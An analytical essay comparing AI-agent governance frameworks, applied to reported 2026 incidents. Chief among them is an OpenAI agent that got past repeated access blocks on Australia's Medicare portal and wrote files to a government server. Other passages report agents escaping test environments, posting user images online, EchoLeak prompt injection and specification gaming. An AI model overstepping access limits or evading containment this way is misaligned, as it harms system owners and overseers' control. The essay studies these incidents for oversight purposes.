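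The heading also affects what people expect of a log. A company that files it under visibility will probably want to record as much as possible, while one that files it under privacy has a reason to record less and delete the data sooner. If the log supports incident reporting, the main concern is whether an outside investigator can read it and match it with other companies' records.

Even a single scheme can put one measure in two categories. The CSET report lists real-time monitoring under both visibility and control, and access control under both control and security. The overlap is untidy but sensible, because a monitor that only raises an alarm provides visibility, while one that can also block a payment provides control too.

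### The Medicare portal incident

Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, has a portal that publishes statistics on what the scheme pays for. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when it reportedly got past repeated access blocks and entered parts of the portal that are closed to the public. The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page dates the incident to 18 June 2026. Australian officials said the agent accessed public and nonpublic files and wrote files to an internal server. They knew of no personal Medicare information that it had accessed.

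OpenAI notified the Australian government, but the government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Both judgements seem fair. The agent had a harmless task and did little damage, but it went where the portal had repeatedly denied it access, and nobody told the owner for more than ten weeks.

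### What the agent did when the portal refused

A human researcher who found the figures locked would probably have emailed the department or done without them. Someone using IAPS's categories would start with alignment and ask why the agent did neither. It may have treated each refusal as a technical obstacle rather than as a decision by the portal's owner.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) described a similar problem in the case of the agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list. It calls this "specification gaming", which means achieving the stated objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. The term fits the Medicare agent fairly well if its user wanted only public information.

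Control is a separate matter, because OpenAI needed limits that would hold even if the agent misjudged a refusal. The CSET report suggested that an agent restricted to a few approved services would be less agentic. That might not have been enough here, since the portal also publishes figures that a researcher has good reason to consult. If the approved list had included the portal, the agent would still have been left to decide what to do about the locked parts. A better rule might stop the agent after a refusal and require it to ask a person.

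Nannini and colleagues argue that limits on an agent's access should sit outside the language model, so that they don't depend on the model's judgement. They also recommend that a system provider begin with a full inventory of its agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This is good advice, but an inventory drawn up before the incident would probably have listed "reads public statistics" and not "writes files to a government server". Because the inventory reflects the provider's expectations, it needs checking against what the agent actually does.

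A profile based on an agent's properties has the same problem. An assessor might rate a research agent's efficacy as low because it collects facts for a person to use. The Medicare agent could evidently do more than collect facts. Reassessing it after the incident would make the profile more accurate, but the assessor would already have recommended too little oversight.

Under the AI Act, an agent like this one might also have fallen outside the high-risk rules. In their survey of agent types, Nannini and colleagues associate agents that search the web and write reports with transparency and copyright rules, whereas a recruitment agent triggers the full set of high-risk duties. Classifying agents by intended use is reasonable for a recruitment agent, whose main danger lies in the job it is supposed to do, but it works less well when the danger is that the agent will do something else.

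A user watching the agent might have stopped it. Some products display an agent's plans and actions as it works, and some let the user edit the plan before the agent starts. But people delegate research so they can do something else, so an automatic monitor is more likely to catch the problem. The CSET report suggests monitors that look for large payments, breaches of usage policy or unusually heavy computing. Repeated refusals from the same website would be an easy signal to add.

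### From June to September

A log could have helped explain the incident but might not have revealed it. OpenAI and the portal's operator would each have had part of the information. Chan, Ezell and colleagues point out that the company running an agent can in principle see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, while a website's operator can see only the agent's interactions with that site. The portal's records could show which files the agent requested, for instance, but not what its user had asked it to do.

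OpenAI's records might not fully explain the agent's reasons either. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much its Astra model's written reasoning can reveal about potential misbehaviour. Investigators can still use a log to reconstruct an agent's actions, which is what the portal's owner most needs, but they should be more cautious about using it to infer what the agent was trying to do.

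The delay could have had two different causes. If OpenAI's staff noticed the breach in June, a better log would have made no difference, and Australia needed a duty to tell the victim promptly. If they noticed only in September, the remedy is a monitor or someone who reviews the logs. The visibility heading covers seeing what happened but not reporting it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* handles this better because it treats incident reporting as a separate function, under response.

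*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* adds practical details, including what a report should contain and what developers and deployers should retain for investigators. If a government received a report in September about a June incident, and the company had deleted the user's instructions after 30 days, nobody could establish whether the user had asked only for public figures.

A legal scheme can turn these expectations into duties, but the reports may still not reach the Australian government. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, companies report serious incidents to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public, according to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. TNW adds that the German wiki incident fits none of the code's categories cleanly. The Medicare breach is probably easier to classify, because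 it involved access to a government's internal server, but a report to the EU would not by itself have informed the Australian government.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover events like the wiki incident. He argued for expanding those laws rather than relying on voluntary disclosure. In the Medicare portal case, an expanded law would need to require notice to the owner of the affected system, wherever that owner is.

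The Future Society's division of duties adds less here than in many other cases. The AI Incident Database lists OpenAI as both developer and deployer, so there weren't several companies that could blame each other. The division would have been much more useful if a travel company had run the agent on OpenAI's model, because the Australian government might then have received three partial explanations and had to work out which company held the logs.

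### Who was harmed

Someone who starts with individual rights may find little relevant in this incident. All four of Ada's invented cases involve harm to the person using the assistant. Here the user may have been satisfied, and officials knew of no patient whose information the agent had accessed. The obvious victim is a government whose refusal the agent ignored. A rights organisation could still point out that the next server might hold medical records. That is a good reason to care, but it doesn't give anyone a claim for this breach.

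Australian law has a similar difficulty. The law firm Sparke Helmore, writing about earlier incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic, explains that a prosecutor would have to prove that a person intended the unauthorised access. That is hard if the AI acted on its own, and some of the evidence may be overseas. The Privacy Act may not apply to files that contain no personal information. The CSET workshop identified the problem of criminal intent in 2024, which supports its choice to put legal guardrails in a separate group.

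Sparke Helmore advises an organisation that suspects an AI company has compromised its systems to notify the company immediately, ask for more information, and consider whether its contracts help. But the portal's operator first has to realise that a visitor is an agent and find out whose it is. Most websites also have no contract with the companies whose agents visit them.

Most of the schemes have little to offer the portal's operator. IAPS's security category is mainly about protecting agents from attackers, whereas the portal needed protection from an agent. The three parties in The Future Society's scheme all supply or use agents, so they don't include the owner of a website that an agent breaks into. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* comes closest to helping, because an agent identifier could have told the operator whom to contact in June, but only if the agent had presented it while getting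 past the blocks and the operator had noticed.

Most of the incident falls outside the scope of Hammond and colleagues' report because it involved only one agent. Their approach would become useful if thousands of research agents tried to get the same locked figures, or if agents began to share ways around the blocks.

Nearly all the schemes leave out how often this kind of breach happens. One known breach could be the only one in millions of research tasks, or the only one that anybody noticed. Frequency could at least be considered under Partnership on AI's heading of impact assessment. Measuring it would require a count of tasks as well as incidents, and the companies that run agents are best placed to count the tasks.

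### Differences of wording

Some of the disagreement between these documents is only about labels. To test whether two labels are equivalent, a reader can swap them and see whether any measure would have to move to a different category. A reader can treat CSET's "trustworthiness" and IAPS's "alignment" as nearly the same thing, and likewise CSET's "reversibility" and IAPS's "rollback".

"Visibility" and "transparency" are nearly interchangeable too. Chan, Ezell and colleagues say they chose "visibility" because they believed regulators used it somewhat more often, and they distinguish both words from "explainability", which concerns why a system produced a particular output. The AI Act, however, covers logging and transparency in separate articles. A company can meet one kind of transparency duty by telling its customers they are dealing with an AI system, even if it keeps no logs.

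"Deployer" is more troublesome because it can refer to different companies. For Chan, Ezell and colleagues, it is the company that runs an AI system and serves it to users. Under the AI Act, it is whoever uses a system under their own authority, except for personal activity. If a software firm runs a screening agent and an employer subscribes to it, the firm is the deployer in the 2024 paper, but the employer is the deployer under the Act. An employer who confused the definitions could easily conclude that the software firm had the duty to supervise the agent.

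Other terms look similar but differ in substance. "Control" in the IAPS guide can be fully automatic, whereas "human oversight" requires a person. An automatic cutoff after three refusals would have given OpenAI more control over the Medicare agent without adding human oversight. If a regulator required only oversight, a company might assign an inattentive employee to watch a screen instead of building a cutoff.

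### Choosing a scheme

The choice of classification depends mostly on what the reader can do. A company about to use an agent could start with IAPS's outcomes and ask how it would achieve each one, then use The Future Society's three roles to check that somebody has agreed to do the work. The company should add a fourth role for outsiders whose systems the agent might enter. A website operator is better off starting with *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, because the operator can't retrain a visiting agent but can decide which identifiers to accept.

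Legislators have a harder choice, because sorting by legal duty, which looks natural to them, can carry over the gaps in existing law. The Act's high-risk list, for example, would direct their attention to recruitment and away from a research agent that gets into a government server. They could instead start from a list of failures or affected people, and then ask which duty would have helped. CDT and Ada are useful at that stage even though they say little about the Medicare breach, because a law written only around that incident would not help the nurse whose assistant bought the more expensive policy.

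Choosing a classification scheme based on one incident would be a mistake. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran a small office vending machine. Claude lost money, sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at The Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

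Identifiers and incident reports would have helped little with the vending machine, since everyone knew whose agent it was and could see the fish. Its owner needed to know whether the agent could do the job and how easily customers could persuade it to give away its stock. This is largely the information problem Kolt describes, which fits this case better than the Medicare breach. Gardhouse and colleagues put unreliable performance first among their five challenges for the AI Act, followed by misuse, privacy, equity and oversight. Of these, only oversight clearly applies to the Medicare agent.

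Trying a scheme on two or three different kinds of incident takes an afternoon and is probably the best way to choose one. A hospital might use a breach, a bad purchase and a case in which the agent did what a careless employee had asked. If the scheme doesn't identify whom to call in one of these cases, the hospital can add the missing role before it buys the agent.

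## Which questions are called urgent or neglected, and where security and rights groups differ

The guides and agendas describe their questions as important, urgent or neglected, sometimes all in one paragraph, but these are separate claims. A question is important if answering it would prevent a lot of harm, urgent if the answer is needed soon, and neglected if few people study it. A question can be neglected without being urgent. For instance, few people study whether an agent is still the same agent after its owner replaces the language model, but a customer who wants a refund this week doesn't need the answer.

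Claims that a question is important, urgent or neglected each need different evidence. Someone who calls a question important should be able to describe the harm and roughly how large it could be. Evidence of urgency would be a deadline or a trend, such as how quickly businesses are adopting agents. Evidence of neglect would be a count of the people, papers or money devoted to the question, which few of these documents give.

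### What each document claims

Hammond and colleagues call the risks from interacting agents "systematically underappreciated and understudied", and they consider it urgent to evaluate them because of the pace of progress and adoption. They suggest that researchers may have overlooked these risks because groups of advanced agents are rare outside tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses, and because single agents already present plenty of unsolved problems. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't measure how much research exists. The rarity of such groups also makes the risks look less urgent, unless the groups are about to become common.

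Raji and Bashir cite figures from the accounting firm KPMG in which deployment of agents by organisations rose from about 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third. This is decent evidence that agent governance as a whole is urgent. It is weaker evidence about collusion or conflict, because a company that uses a single agent for a routine task, such as filing expense claims, adds little to either risk.

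The same review provides a rough check on neglect. Raji and Bashir label five of the 21 peer-reviewed works in their review as at least partly legal analysis. One title mentions privacy and one mentions security, but none mentions consumers, incidents or interactions between agents. The sample is small and depends on the search terms, which might miss a paper on collusion between pricing programs because it never uses the phrase "agentic AI governance". Still, a funder would learn more from a larger count of this kind than from another statement that a topic is understudied.

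The IAPS field guide bases its claims of neglect on its authors' knowledge of who works in the area. CSET's workshop report mostly claims that its problems are important, but its focus on problems the market might not fix comes close to predicting that they will be neglected.

The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that the problem is urgent. In a passage that Wiggin quotes, it says the harms will become "progressively more impactful and harder to manage" as assistants become part of daily life and digital infrastructure. This is a good kind of argument for acting early because it explains why delay would make the problem worse. But Ada's cases are invented, so they aren't evidence of how quickly the gaps in the law are getting harder to close.

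CDT doesn't rank its six topics. Security comes first in the list, but that doesn't make it the top priority.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) sorts research problems into near, medium and long term by urgency and tractability. For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked specialists to score research areas.

| Document | Main claims | Basis for the claims | Ranking |
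|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Important, and the market may not fix it | Discussion among invited experts | None |
| IAPS field guide | Important and neglected | Authors' knowledge of the field | None |
| CDT | Important, with answers needed before agents act | Reported failures and companies' own terms | None |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Important and urgent | Legal analysis of four invented cases | None |
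| Hammond and colleagues | Important, urgent and neglected | Case studies, the pace of adoption, and reasons why researchers might overlook the risks | A top priority for miscoordination and for selection pressures, but no overall order |
| Kolt; *Infrastructure for AI Agents*; *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* | Important | Legal, technical and conceptual argument | None |
| *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* | Urgent or tractable to different degrees | Authors' judgement | Three rough groups |
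| O'Brien and colleagues | Important and tractable, with some claims of neglect | Ratings by 53 experts | Numerical scores |

### A ranking by 53 experts

IAPS published the expert survey in May 2025, a month after its field guide, and Jam Kraprayoon worked on both. The survey covers 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, most of them not specific to agents, and deliberately leaves out law and policy. Each expert chose familiar areas and rated them from 1 to 5 on two statements, one about importance and one about tractability. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant progress.

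O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average scores for importance and tractability to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. Overseeing and monitoring agents ranked fourth with 19.70, based on 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability. Evaluating groups of agents ranked seventh, and the security of such groups ranked eighth. These results give Hammond and colleagues some support on importance.

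The exact order is fragile, however. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and only three of them rated the importance of the top area, forecasting what new abilities larger models will have. All three gave it the maximum of 5. If one had given it a 3, its score would have fallen from 21.25 to about 18.4, and it would have ranked sixth. Nine people rated agent oversight, so its place is a little more secure. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as directional, which seems right.

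Tractability ratings are a useful addition because they separate a problem's importance from what a particular grant could achieve. Controlling access to AI systems and hardening their interfaces scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. A foundation with $10 million might reasonably leave this work to a government with a larger budget and more time.

The survey had no question about how much work or money each area already gets, so its scores can't show which areas are neglected. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless conclude that tests for dangerous abilities are "undercapitalized" relative to their importance. They cite, among other evidence, five respondents who named a lack of funding for talented researchers as the main bottleneck. That may be true, but researchers rarely think their own field has too much money, and most of the experts surveyed were invited because they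 had written leading papers in each area.

### Partnership on AI's method, applied to two agents

A hospital with several agents and one employee to watch them needs to rank its agents, not research areas. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, offers a way to do this in its 2025 report on real-time failure detection. Its method weighs the stakes, how reversible the agent's actions are, and what the agent can do.

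Suppose the hospital has two agents. One reads patients' complaints and drafts replies, which an employee checks and sends. The other orders and pays for stationery, up to £200 at a time.

The complaints agent's work has higher stakes, since a letter might concern a missed diagnosis. But its drafts are easy to delete, and it can't contact anyone. The stationery agent deals with trivial matters, but it spends money without approval, and the hospital may struggle to get a payment back. The hospital still has to decide how much weight to give each factor. In this case neither agent needs much live monitoring, because an employee already checks the letters and the stationery agent can at worst buy too many envelopes.

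Now suppose the hospital lets the complaints agent send its replies without an employee reading them first. The complaints are the same, but a letter that reveals one patient's illness to another can't be unsent. The complaints agent should now come well ahead of the stationery agent. It needs a monitor that can hold a suspicious message before it is sent, because an alert afterward would be too late.

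This method is practical, and the hospital can reapply it whenever an agent gets a new permission. It also treats privacy better than a threshold based on deaths or dollars, because a leak can be irreversible even if nobody loses money. The method isn't meant to show which questions researchers neglect.

### Other agendas from 2026

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* lists near-term problems that affect agents already in use and need only extensions of existing techniques. These include monitoring agents as they run, enforcing limits from outside the model, and designing screens that direct a supervisor's attention to what matters. Its long-term problems include agent identity and a theory of how groups of agents behave.

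Much of the apparent disagreement with Hammond and colleagues, who call the evaluation of multi-agent risks urgent, comes from discussing different kinds of work. The theory comes last because nobody understands it well enough to work on it directly, though it may still be urgent. Testing two companies' agents together before release is much more feasible and doesn't have to wait for the theory.

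*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorts its open problems into three tiers by how much governance the interacting agents share, and does not combine them into one ranking. Two agents in the same hospital, for example, answer to one management that can change both, while the hospital's agent and a stranger's may have few rules in common. The report also warns that some oversight techniques rely on properties of current models that may not last, which gives researchers a reason to study replacements while those techniques still work.

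Other bodies list quite different subjects. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, an Oxford report funded by the Balliol Interdisciplinary Institute, covers human labour, journalism and the future of democracy. In its report on agentic AI, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, said it would hold workshops with industry, produce new guidance on automated decisions and profiling, and work with other regulators. These plans are a weaker guide to what matters most than a research agenda is, but the ICO has agreed to carry them out.

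### What security groups and rights groups put first

IAPS and the Australian Signals Directorate write mostly from a security perspective, while CDT, the Ada Lovelace Institute and consumer groups start from people's rights and interests. They differ first in whom they want to protect. The directorate writes mainly for organisations that build or run agents, and wants to keep attackers out. IAPS's survey is about protecting the public from disasters. CDT and Ada are more concerned with people like the nurse in Leeds, whose assistant works properly but buys her the more expensive insurance policy.

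This affects which harms each group raises first. A security specialist is likely to start with an event, such as an agent breaking into a server or paying a fake supplier. Rights groups more often describe gradual harms, such as a company learning enough about a customer to charge her more. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* (October 2026) calls agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", the practice of setting a person's price based on what a company knows about them.

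The nurse's £40 loss is far below the survey's threshold for severe harm, but small harms can qualify if enough people use the same product. If an assistant cost close to 200 million people £40 each, the total would reach $10 billion. A survey of mostly technical experts could still miss such harms. Of the respondents who gave their background, 84% named machine learning or computer science as their main field and 7% named policy or governance. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this may have underrepresented views on privacy and fairness.

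The two groups also rely on different evidence. Security researchers attack an agent and report whether the attack worked, or they study incidents, while Ada relied largely on legal analysis. Neither approach shows how often the harm happens.

Security guides tend to recommend measures that prevent harm, such as limited access, closed test environments and monitors. Rights groups want limits on how companies use data, a duty to serve the user, and a way to get redress. They can already cite some enforceable law. Ashurst's *Free agent?* explains that UK consumer protection law applies whether a business uses people or AI agents to deal with its customers. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces that law, can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover.

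### Where the division breaks down

The CSET report covers security, privacy and the law, so it doesn't fit neatly with either the security or the rights groups. CDT's concerns include prompt injection. Hammond and colleagues list privacy loss and liability among the implications of multi-agent risk.

Real failures can also concern both security and rights groups. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* examines EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. A security team would call this a prompt injection and a privacy regulator would call it a data breach, but Microsoft's fix addressed both concerns.

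The law may also bring security and rights groups closer together. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over allegedly unsafe testing, including the intrusion at Hugging Face, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Keeping an agent inside its test environment is a classic security problem, and the state is now trying to enforce that containment in court.

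The more lasting difference is about permission. Security researchers mostly look for someone who exceeds their access, while CDT and Ada also object to what a company does with access the user has granted. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a case in between, in which an agent carries information across contexts that its user would normally keep separate. If an assistant is allowed to read both the user's work and personal inboxes, access controls won't stop it from mentioning a medical appointment to the user's manager, but a rule about what each piece of information can be used for might.

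Even when both camps ask for liability, they may want different things from it. Someone worried about security mainly wants developers to take more care. A large fine paid to the state could achieve that without returning the nurse's £40, which is what she wants. But if the company only has to refund the few customers who notice and complain, it has little reason to change the assistant. A good liability rule would have to compensate customers and also make developers take more care, and drafters who take advice from only one camp could easily forget one of these aims.

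### Logs that help investigators and expose users

Security and rights groups both want activity logs, but they have reasons to disagree about what the logs should include. Chan and colleagues acknowledged in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that more detailed logs are more useful but raise greater privacy concerns.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sides fairly openly with investigators. It recommends that companies store complete records of everything that enters and leaves the model and the software around it, and remove sensitive details before including the logs in incident reports. EchoLeak illustrates the need for complete records, because an investigator needs the email, the intermediate prompts and the final output to explain why the assistant obeyed an attacker, and nobody could know beforehand which of a thousand emails would matter.

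*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that the material an attacker planted may no longer exist after the incident. The paper therefore calls it crucial to collect as much as possible of the information the agent had at each stage. In the nurse's case, that could include letters about her health and her sister's email about a divorce.

Storing agent logs creates a new target for attackers. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reported that the research outlet Cybernews had found an exposed storage area belonging to the AI service 302.ai. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs that contained personal information. Nobody has confirmed that a malicious person accessed the files, and the logs recorded conversations rather than agents' actions. An agent's log could well be more revealing, because it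 may also show what the agent read and did in its user's accounts.

Removing names gives only limited privacy protection. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from pseudonymised or combined data. A colleague could probably identify a nurse from a log that omits her name but shows her night shifts, a clinic in Leeds and her daughter's school.

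The March 2026 paper from the DRCF, a group of UK regulators, states that ICO rules require traceable logs and meaningful human involvement "to ensure accountability and data minimisation". To satisfy both aims, a company must decide how much of a log an investigation would need, and the paper's summary doesn't specify how much that is.

One compromise is to keep complete logs for a short time and extend the period when the risk is higher. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites Anthropic's 2025 policy as a model. It set storage at 30 days by default and up to two years when the company detected a violation of its rules. The paper suggests longer storage for agents that help with financial decisions or can buy things from a user's accounts. This makes sense for investigators, but these agents' logs are also among the most sensitive, so the people a leak could harm most would have their data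 stored the longest.

The paper also discusses agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic keep no data from approved customers by default. It suggests that strict conditions for these agreements could reduce misuse. Both a charity that helps people escape violent partners and a scammer would have good reason to want such an agreement. The companies have to tell them apart before approving them, because there may be no log to check later.

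For disputed purchases, a smaller record could work better than a complete one. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task.

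The article proposes a signed record that links the user's account, the agent and the task. It would contain specific limits, such as 15 minutes of searching and no purchases. The user would see and approve these limits beforehand, and the systems involved would check them before each action. The record could show, without anyone reading the user's other messages, that the agent had no authority to buy the shirt.

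For shopping agents, a small record like this would remove much of the conflict between investigators and users. It wouldn't have explained EchoLeak, where the cause was hidden in the content the assistant read. Lawmakers could therefore require the small record widely and be more cautious with complete logs, storing them only briefly and letting few people open them.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would partly address this problem. It would generally require agents with authority to act for a user to keep real-time records of their actions, and it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying that authority. But it would not expressly require the unbroken chain of evidence across companies that the person with the unwanted shirt needs.

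People outside rights groups also worry about surveillance. Respondents to the IAPS survey who wanted more money for monitoring AI agents noted how much this monitoring overlaps with ordinary surveillance, and they recommended prioritizing monitoring outside direct government control.

### The priorities against the evidence from 2026

Security groups can point to a lot of recent evidence. Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, including the Medicare breach. Most were from May or June. California's lawsuit alleges that agents escaped control more than 80 times. No court has tested that figure yet, and the two counts may use different definitions. Neither count gives a rate, but they show that loss of control, which could seem speculative when IAPS listed it in April 2025, has become a practical problem.

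The evidence on malicious use makes a stronger case that the problem is urgent than that it is neglected. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents since September. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. If that is right, the most pressing job is to get hospitals and small businesses to adopt protections that already exist, and help with installing updates would do more for them than a research grant.

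There is also at least one well-documented privacy harm. In September, OpenAI said that its research agents had posted 53 user-supplied images to outside image-hosting sites, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Agents Posted 53 User Images Online* (2026). The company also said it couldn't trace the images to individual users, which presumably makes it hard to warn them. If it had removed the link between images and users to protect their privacy, that sensible precaution would have caused the difficulty.

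The evidence on harm to consumers is much thinner. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that a coalition of global banks fears shopping agents could expose card details and outpace consumer protections. Banks see a lot of fraud, so their warning deserves attention, but it doesn't document losses. Banks may also prefer rules that keep payments under their control. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Associated Press, 2026) opens with a man who tried Meta's new agent while selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, then discusses the privacy concerns such agents raise. His example helps show how people encounter these products, but one seller's experiment can't show how often things go wrong.

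Consumer harm may be rare, or it may just be harder to notice. An agent's break-in may show up in the server owner's records, but when an assistant chooses the £450 policy over the £410 one, every system records a successful purchase and the customer is pleased. OpenAI's 19 cases come from a process designed to find misbehaving agents, so they can't show whether security deserves more attention than consumer protection.

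Some regulators are already working on these questions. The page for the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* notes that the four UK regulators in the DRCF issued a joint statement on 30 October 2026 about protecting people and businesses as the use of personal agents grows. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents*, published on 4 December 2026, says the commission had spent recent weeks in contact with global technology companies about agents and other personalised tools. The commission is the lead EU privacy regulator for those companies.

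Measurement seems to be missing. Researchers could give several shopping agents the same request under different user profiles, such as a careful shopper and someone who never checks, then compare the prices, sellers and any commissions. This wouldn't require access to anyone's logs, and a small team could probably do it for far less than the $10 million in the IAPS survey. The CMA could run the same test and fine the company responsible if it found that an agent had misled its users.
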